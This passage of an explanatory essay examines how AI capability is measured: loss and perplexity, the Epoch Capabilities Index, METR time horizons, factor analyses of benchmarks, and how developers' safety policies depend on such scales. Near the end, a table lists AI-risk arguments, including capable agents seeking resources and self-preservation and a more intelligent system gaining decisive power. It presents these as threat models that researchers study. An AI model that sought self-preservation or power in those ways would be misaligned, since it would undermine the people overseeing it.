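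Scaling laws predict how far loss will fall, but not what a model will be able to do. Suppose that a proof is 1,000 tokens long and that a single token decides whether it is right. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1 to 50 per cent, it goes from almost never finding the proof to finding it half the time. Yet the average loss on the proof drops by only 0.004, and a model could easily achieve the same drop by predicting punctuation slightly better.

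Across many tasks, though, loss and ability do go together. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models' average benchmark scores with how far they could compress text, and found a nearly linear relationship. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it can give short codes to likely words. The result is respectable evidence that a model with lower loss will usually be better at other things too. It does not show that equal drops in loss are equal gains in intelligence, because benchmark scores have no proper unit either.

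### From preschooler to researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the models along this trend to students of different ages in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. His chart plots effective compute, the adjusted measure of computing power that Davidson used, on a logarithmic vertical axis. Beside the rising line, he labeled GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school student and GPT-4 a smart high school student. He estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, half from more computing power and half from better algorithms. He predicted that another jump of the same size would produce an automated AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that believing this only required believing in "straight lines on a graph".

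However, the straight line plots computing power, and only the labels connect it to ability. The labels amount to mental ages like those Stern used to calculate the first IQs, except that Stern's came from testing children and Aschenbrenner's from a general impression of the models. GPT-4 knew far more law than any high school student but made counting mistakes that few of them would make. Mental age also stops being useful after adolescence, and the next label after the high school student is a job.

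*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), the source of the earlier example of two pupils' exam marks, puts Aschenbrenner among several forecasters who choose a threshold on some measure and extend the trend until it gets there. This method is legitimate, but the conclusion depends mostly on which threshold they choose. Aschenbrenner's ladder has held up better as a forecast than its weakness as a scale would suggest, since OpenAI's agents were already doing part of a researcher's job by October 2026.

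Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2025 blog post called "Three Observations" that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this scale, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also wrote that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

Intelligence cancels out when we combine these statements. If *R* is resources and *I* = ln *R* is intelligence, then value that grew exponentially with intelligence, say as e^(2*I*), would equal *R*², and ten times the resources would bring a hundred times the value. Value that grows super-exponentially with intelligence eventually outpaces every power of *R*. So Altman was predicting that the value of AI will rise far faster than spending on it, which is a bold claim about money that economists could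 check. He could have made the same prediction by defining intelligence as *R* instead of ln *R* and saying that value rises less steeply with it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure performance on tasks directly, but each is useful only for a short time. Models below a certain level all score zero, models above a certain level all score 100 per cent, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, tries to get around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale covering a wider range of ability.

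The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items on one common scale. Every model gets a capability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a score of 88 per cent puts a model 2 units above the benchmark and a score of 27 per cent puts it 1 unit below. Two models with those scores are therefore 3 units apart.

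This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy one. A newer model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one, and the newest scores 50 per cent on the hard one. The newer model is 2 units above the old one, and the newest is 2 units above that, so the newest is 4 units above the old one. In practice a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from a table of scores with many gaps.

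The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, while an earlier version gave GPT-5 2.7. Epoch does claim that the scale is linear, which would make it an interval scale. A rise from 100 to 110 should then, in theory, be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150.

But the distances between models depend on the logistic curve, which Epoch chose. On that curve, going from 50 to 88 per cent on a benchmark is a gain of 2 units, and going from 88 to 98 is a gain of nearly 2. If Epoch had used a straight line cut off at 0 and 100, the first gain would be almost four times as large as the second. Lewis points out that such a line fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve does. Individual gaps are therefore less reliable, but changing the curve would rarely change which of two models comes out ahead. He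 thinks the broad picture would look much the same, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

Early results from Epoch's method implied that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found GPT-5 the smaller advance. Epoch's researchers suggested that the models released in between had made GPT-5 seem like less of an advance, or that they themselves had too little data on the older models. Lewis suspects that there is no fact of the matter about which jump was larger.

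### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures models in a familiar unit, the working time of skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a logistic curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

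Suppose that a model's time horizon is two hours and that its odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. (In practice, how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer varies from model to model.) The odds are then 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, a 67 per cent chance of success, and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task, a 33 per cent chance. The model reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of half an hour or less.

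The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals started each task without prior context, like new employees, so somebody who already knew the software would probably have been quicker.

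METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

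The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, however, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Nobody outside METR can rule that out. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

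Time has a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful, but some tenfold increases are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to work out how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

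The kind of task also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Even on this task, newer models had moved from clearly below the bar to slightly above it within a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons that forecasters derive from the Epoch index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and an error of that size could move a forecast by years.

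### OpenAI returns to loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed going back to loss as a measure of AI models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a huge amount of data. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by log-perplexity and to base shared safety standards on that measure. He published OpenAI's log-perplexity record, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not seen in training.

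overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. They become easier to grasp as the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token, strictly a geometric mean, which is e^(−log-perplexity).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent |
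| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47 per cent |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50 per cent |

A rise of only seven percentage points, from 40 to 47 per cent, separates GPT-4 from a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. This difference in ability cannot be predicted from loss. When the chart appeared, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on its vertical axis.

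Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Yet anyone who used both could tell them apart within minutes. In those years OpenAI had improved its models mainly through post-training, the further training that comes after text prediction, and by teaching them to reason at length before answering. Log-perplexity doesn't capture either kind of improvement.

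A model's loss also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. If the developer merges the two into a single token, the model gives it a probability of one quarter and the loss becomes 1.39, although the prediction is just as good. OpenAI switched to different tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts that, but accepts that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

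### Why one graph is straight and the other explosive

Someone who looks at the Epoch index sees AI improving steadily, and someone who looks at time horizons sees it shooting upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If we start from GPT-5 and apply that rule in both directions, we get:

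| Index | Time horizon | Gain in horizon over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 34 minutes | |
| 145 | 1 hour 9 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 155 | 4 hours 34 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 160 | 9 hours 8 minutes | 4 hours 34 minutes |

Epoch and METR use nearly the same equation. In METR's version, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people need for it, and a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. Epoch plots ability directly, whereas METR reports the time horizon, which is the exponential of ability. If we instead plot the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes, the exponential growth disappears, because each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points.

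Lewis doubts that a model's capability is proportional to its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single upgrade would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

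He thinks the exponential growth may come from people rather than machines. The time a person needs for a problem seems to grow exponentially as the problem gets harder for them. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables in a second, while a child has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with the textbooks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an hour, but we wouldn't normally say the student is hundreds of times better at maths. The length of a task therefore depends on who is doing it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code.

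One reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a machine that does tasks twice as long may well be twice as useful. Lewis takes this seriously but thinks task length is only loosely linked to usefulness. In METR's studies, AI went from slowing software engineers down by about 20 per cent to speeding them up by about 20 per cent, while horizons rose roughly fivefold. He prefers economic figures, which at least measure something people care about. Extrapolating these also has problems, however. A reader of the essay noted that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years if it kept growing at the same rate.

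Lewis's other main objection concerns the apparent speed-up in 2024 on both graphs. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. If two independent measures sped up at the same time, that would be good evidence of a real acceleration. But in 2024 developers also introduced reasoning models, and researchers began publishing many new reasoning tests, which separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did.

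METR's tasks similarly combine two kinds. The shortest consist of a single action, and the longer ones chain many actions together. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes 60 per cent. A 5-point gain on single steps therefore becomes a 25-point gain once METR starts to rely on longer tasks. Fitting one curve to both kinds of task can also have odd effects. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about a quarter, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50 per cent earlier.

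Lewis argues only that two instruments with the same flaw cannot confirm each other, and does not claim to have shown that the 2024 acceleration was false.

Despite this critique, a model that scores higher than another across many benchmarks is probably more capable at whatever those benchmarks test, on any sensible choice of axis. We can often rank the gaps between models too, at least when the gaps differ greatly, just as we can say that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. But we cannot measure how fast AI is improving from a ranking alone. A company that releases one excellent model moves the top of the ranking up by one place, but it could move it up a hundred places by releasing the same progress as a hundred successive models.

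### Forecasts and safety decisions

Forecasters can use an index without believing that it measures true intelligence, as long as it keeps a stable relation to something they want to predict. Epoch AI calls its assumption of a single capability "over-simplified" but gets several results from it with little work, because other people have already run the tests. One result is that the computing power developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch also proposes using the index to warn of the start of an intelligence explosion. In simulated data, it could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months.

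A sudden doubling in the rate of progress is also harder to explain as an effect of the choice of units than a gradual curve is. Stretching the scale smoothly changes the rates just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2. Over longer periods, stretching the scale can change the ratio. Suppose the index rises by a steady 15 points a year, which is three doublings of the time horizon. Progress is then constant in index points, but each year models gain eight times as many hours of time horizon as they did the year before.

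This matters because Anthropic has written a rate of progress into its safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger precautions. The relevant threshold is met if overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI. In the example of steady progress, a company that counted hours would meet the first condition every year, while one that counted index points would never meet it. The policy therefore needs an interval scale, or at least an agreement to treat some measure as one.

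Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic split the record at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

| Model at the split | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
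|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope barely depends on where Anthropic splits the record, but the later one more than doubles if a late split leaves few models to fit. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but credited human research rather than AI. The index played no part in that judgement, because its slope would be the same whether humans or AI had caused the speed-up.

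Seven months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic was closer to the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated the company with access to internal evidence and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The public case therefore rests heavily on the index.

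From that factor of two, Cotra infers a much larger boost to researchers' labour, because labour is only one ingredient of progress, alongside computing power for training and experiments. In her simple model, the boost to labour is the square of the boost to algorithmic progress. She arrives at a boost of four to nine times to begin with, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas have gone. Squaring magnifies any error in the index. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, differ by a factor of 2.3, but their squares differ by a factor of 5.3.

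The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on elapsed time. One of its signs of critical self-improvement is AI that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent, but comparing two particular models is easier than justifying a scale for all models.

Pachocki's proposal would add a different kind of rule. Altman hopes that AI companies will agree on common limits, and one option is to set a minimum log-perplexity for models. This would require less of the measure than Anthropic's threshold does, because regulators would only have to tell whether a model is above or below the minimum. They would still need a shared text and a way to correct for different tokens, and for now OpenAI's figures come from private code that no other company can test its models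 on.

A cap on perplexity would also leave developers free to improve their models in every other way. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the effect of these other improvements using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

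## Do the abilities of AI models vary along one dimension?

The Epoch index gives each AI model a single capability score. This makes sense only if models that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on the others. Since 2023, researchers have checked this with the methods psychologists use on people, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. They agree that scores mostly rise together, but their counts of the underlying abilities range from one to eight.

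### One factor, three or eight

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 1,232 models on 22 tests from a public leaderboard. Most of the tests were multiple-choice exams in subjects such as virology and world religions. The average correlation between two tests was 0.84. One factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, well above the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people, and a different leaderboard with 88 models gave the same figure. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten tests at random and extracted a general factor from each. Across a hundred repetitions, the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average, so the general factor depended little on which of the leaderboard's tests were used.

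The 1,232 models were not independent, however. Ilić lists 25 of them, picked at random, and about half are retrained versions of Meta's Llama. Ilić also started with 60 tests and dropped most of them because too many models scored close to chance. In 2024 Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests, and the general factor's share was 66 per cent. They preferred to call it a factor of achievement rather than intelligence, and noted that none of the tests covered spatial ability.

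Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Twenty-nine models are very few for factor analysis, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. But the researchers found nearly the same groups of tasks when they repeated the analysis with Bayesian statistics, which cope better with small samples.

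Their most interesting result is about instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it raised one ability and lowered another, which should not happen if there is only one ability.

A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied how 77 models that had not been instruction-tuned scored on eight benchmarks (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Within a family of models, such as the sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training,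 but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same computing power.

Ruan and colleagues then used the components to accurately forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results alone. This is better evidence that the components are meaningful than any share of variance they explain, because the forecast result was not in the original table. But the forecast depended mainly on models' programming ability, so a single general score would have lost useful information.

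At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include long-document comprehension, graduate-level reasoning, and social and ethical judgement. Two of the models had almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, but quite different profiles across the eight factors.

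### Why the counts differ

Some of the correlation between test scores comes from mixing old and new models, just as pupils with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Suppose that four old models score either 10 or 30 on maths and on writing, and four new models score either 70 or 90, with each group covering every combination. Maths and writing scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but across all eight models their correlation is 0.9, and the first principal component accounts for 95 per cent of the variance.

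Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. This share fell to 77 per cent when Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, so that each model was judged against what was expected for its release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between 19 language and reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for model size, measured by the number of parameters. Age and size therefore explain part of the general factor, but most of it remains after allowing for them.

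Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the models had no general ability in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a much larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor was enough, accounting for 75 per cent of the variance.

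The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. Burnell's tasks included four tests of pure language modelling, and these formed a factor of their own. Ilić's leaderboards had no such tests, so Ilić could not have found that factor. The ADeLe Team, researchers who design scales for measuring AI, adds that an ability can show up as a factor only if it varies among the models, as is also true for people. For example, the ability to reason at length before answering would not show up while no model had it, might look like a major factor once half of them did, and would fade again once they all reasoned equally well.

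Researchers can also describe the same scores in different ways. If maths and writing scores correlate at 0.6, we can describe them with a general factor that accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and a contrast between maths and writing that accounts for the other 20 per cent. Or we can use a mostly mathematical factor and a mostly verbal one, which account for 50 per cent each. Both descriptions fit the data equally well. Maimon and colleagues required their eight skills to be uncorrelated. Ilić had avoided this requirement because it rules out a general factor from the start. Maimon and colleagues accept that eight is not the one correct number of skills.

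Kearns ran into the same kind of problem. When the analysis assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability, one factor explained 72 per cent of what the tasks had in common. With an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch uses, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns thinks the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, but it split in two under the S-shaped curve whether or not the analysis accounted for size, so the shape of the curve seems to have caused the split.

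Nobody can tell from a table of scores how many abilities AI models have, but a general factor can still be a useful summary, as it is for people.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI has compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that took them. The median rank correlation is 0.73. For benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, it is 0.79, and for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding, it is 0.68. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

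If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that when one model beats another on one benchmark, it also wins on a second benchmark about 77 per cent of the time. The figure is about 75 per cent for benchmarks of different kinds and about 80 per cent for benchmarks of the same kind. A model's maths results therefore predict its coding results almost as well as they predict its results on another maths test. Epoch warns that some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and that benchmarks covering many years of models will agree more than those covering only recent ones.

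Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for other patterns in the scores behind its index as of 2025. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance, less than in most of the earlier studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied, ranging from competition maths to a game about building factories. The second component is only slightly larger than expected from random data. Models that score highly on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and very hard maths. This component is the "Claudiness" of the title. Its five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

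Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, a rich school may have good teams in every sport because it hires a coach for each one. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

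Training an AI in one area has sometimes improved its abilities in others and sometimes not. Skill at Go gave AlphaGo no other ability, whereas training language models simply to predict text from the web made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch counts the Claude component as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because practice in one field might still help in others.

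Epoch suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component, as they should in a deep world. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. People also tend to publicise tests that the best models fail, which would make unusual abilities look more independent of the general component than they are.

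AI companies could test this more directly by taking two copies of a model, training one further on software tasks alone, and then giving both exams in law, biology and negotiation. In a purely deep world the trained copy would improve at everything, and in a purely contingent one it would improve only at software. The result would probably be somewhere in between, and it might vary between pairs of abilities. Making models larger, as in the families that Ruan and colleagues studied, doesn't answer the question, because a larger training run usually includes more text on every subject.

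Models could keep getting better at everything in both the contingent and the deep world, but in the contingent world each improvement would cost extra money. A company there could avoid building a model that is good at hacking by not training it to hack, whereas in the deep world hacking ability would improve along with everything else.

### Putting people on the scale

A single scale is much harder to defend when people as well as AI models take the tests. Epoch's equation implies that a test taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is roughly true of many pairs of models. But one number per test taker can't reproduce the scores of both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite.

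An August 2026 version of the index therefore covers four abilities instead of one. It also includes nine levels of human test taker, from the average person to committees of experts.

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles. The best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers questions that often need specialist knowledge. The best models had passed every human level.
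- Agentic capabilities cover long tasks in which a model has to act, such as fixing software. The best models were about level with skilled generalists.
- Legacy question answering covers older language tests. People are ahead, but only because nobody has run most of these tests on current models.

AI models' lead over experts in science comes partly from memory. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 95 per cent, experts scored 81 per cent, and skilled people without the relevant training scored 22 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that has memorised much of chemistry, physics and biology has an advantage on such a test, but doing science also involves deciding what to investigate and running experiments.

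The four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the best models below the average person on puzzles.

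How models compare with people is a separate question from how scores correlate among models. Imagine three models that score 70, 80 and 90 on a science exam and 10, 20 and 30 on visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one component accounts for all the variance. A person who scores 40 on the exam and 95 on the puzzles is far from the line through the models' scores. The three models differ in only one way, yet all of them are very jagged compared with the person. The ADeLe Team, however, calls it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and also that they are jagged.

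Haznitrama and colleagues found this combination in real models. Besides their factor analysis, they gave ten models and small groups of people three neuropsychological tests. In one, the test taker opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box where it has not been before. People mainly had trouble remembering what they had already done. The average score of 11 volunteers rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they were given a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. When GPT-5 also got the information in words, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99.

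On all three tests the models did better with words than with pictures. People showed no clear gap on the box-opening test, and they found abstract pattern puzzles easier as pictures. Because so many models share this weakness, it can be a large difference between models and people without explaining much of the variation among models. Even strong models were inconsistent with pictures. Over three identical runs of the easy picture version of the box-opening test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.41 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run is a poor guide to what it can do.

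Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tests difficult. Two people's results typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well, at 0.72 and 0.79, but the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Models with higher average scores on standard benchmarks still tended to score higher on the three tests, with a correlation of 0.86, even though most of them struggled with different versions than people did. With only ten models and 11 people, the exact figures are uncertain. The two models that resembled people were also the strongest, so the difference may shrink as models improve.

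### Choosing the abilities in advance

The ADeLe Team proposes deciding beforehand which abilities to measure, instead of looking for factors. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including ones for attention, comprehension, reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Experts wrote a guide for judging how much of each ability a question demands. A question about compound interest, for instance, might demand a lot of quantitative reasoning but little knowledge of biology. A model's profile shows how its success rate falls as the demands on each scale rise.

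These levels describe the questions, so a model's profile does not change when a competitor releases a better model, whereas scores on the Epoch index can shift as new models and benchmarks are added. ADeLe also makes testable predictions. Suppose we pick one question that GPT-4o gets right and one that it gets wrong, both from kinds of task that were not used to build its profile. ADeLe gives the first question the higher chance of success about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

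The team also used the scales to examine 14 benchmarks. For nine of them, including tests made from the SAT and the LSAT (an American law school entrance exam), it found no overlap between the abilities they are said to measure and those they actually measure. This is another reason for caution about the factor studies, whose authors often name their factors after what the tests are supposed to measure. ADeLe has weaknesses too. The choice of 18 scales is a matter of judgement, and the first version covers 15 models that are now old. It also gives no overall ranking unless somebody decides how to weight the scales.

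*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the leading account of how human abilities are organised. The model has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They test a machine on ten broad abilities, choose to weight them equally, and report the total as a percentage.

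The list of abilities is more useful than the overall percentage, because machines with the same percentage can be good at quite different jobs. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, but few employers would want it because it could not remember earlier work. Another machine could score 90 per cent by being slightly weak at everything. The list may also omit abilities that nearly everyone has, because it comes from a model that psychologists developed to explain how people differ.

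## Which other conclusions about AI danger need a single quantity?

A machine's scores on ten abilities don't by themselves show whether it is dangerous. People who warn about AI usually argue from general statements about intelligence. Apart from the intelligence explosion, five of these statements matter most, and we can restate each one to assume as little as possible.

| Conclusion | What it needs to assume about intelligence |
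|---|---|
| AI will pass through the human range quickly | In each field, we can rank machines against people and date the results |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goal | Being good at reaching goals does not settle which goals a machine has |
| Capable agents seek resources and self-preservation | The agent can plan ahead and knows that people could switch it off |
| A more intelligent system gains decisive power | The system beats its rivals at the abilities that bring power |
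| One capability threshold can mark the onset of danger | All the dangerous abilities appear above one point on a single scale |

Only the last conclusion needs a single scale for all AI systems. The other four may still be false, but intelligence having many dimensions would not by itself make them false.

### Crossing the human range

Bostrom expected AI to cross the range of human intelligence quickly because he thought that range was short, and calling it short requires a scale with meaningful distances. But his conclusion is about time, so we can check it in any one field that has a ranking, using the dates when AI reached different ranks. In chess, the program Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion fourteen years later. In Go, a program still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional in 2013. Three years later,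 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, with no head start.

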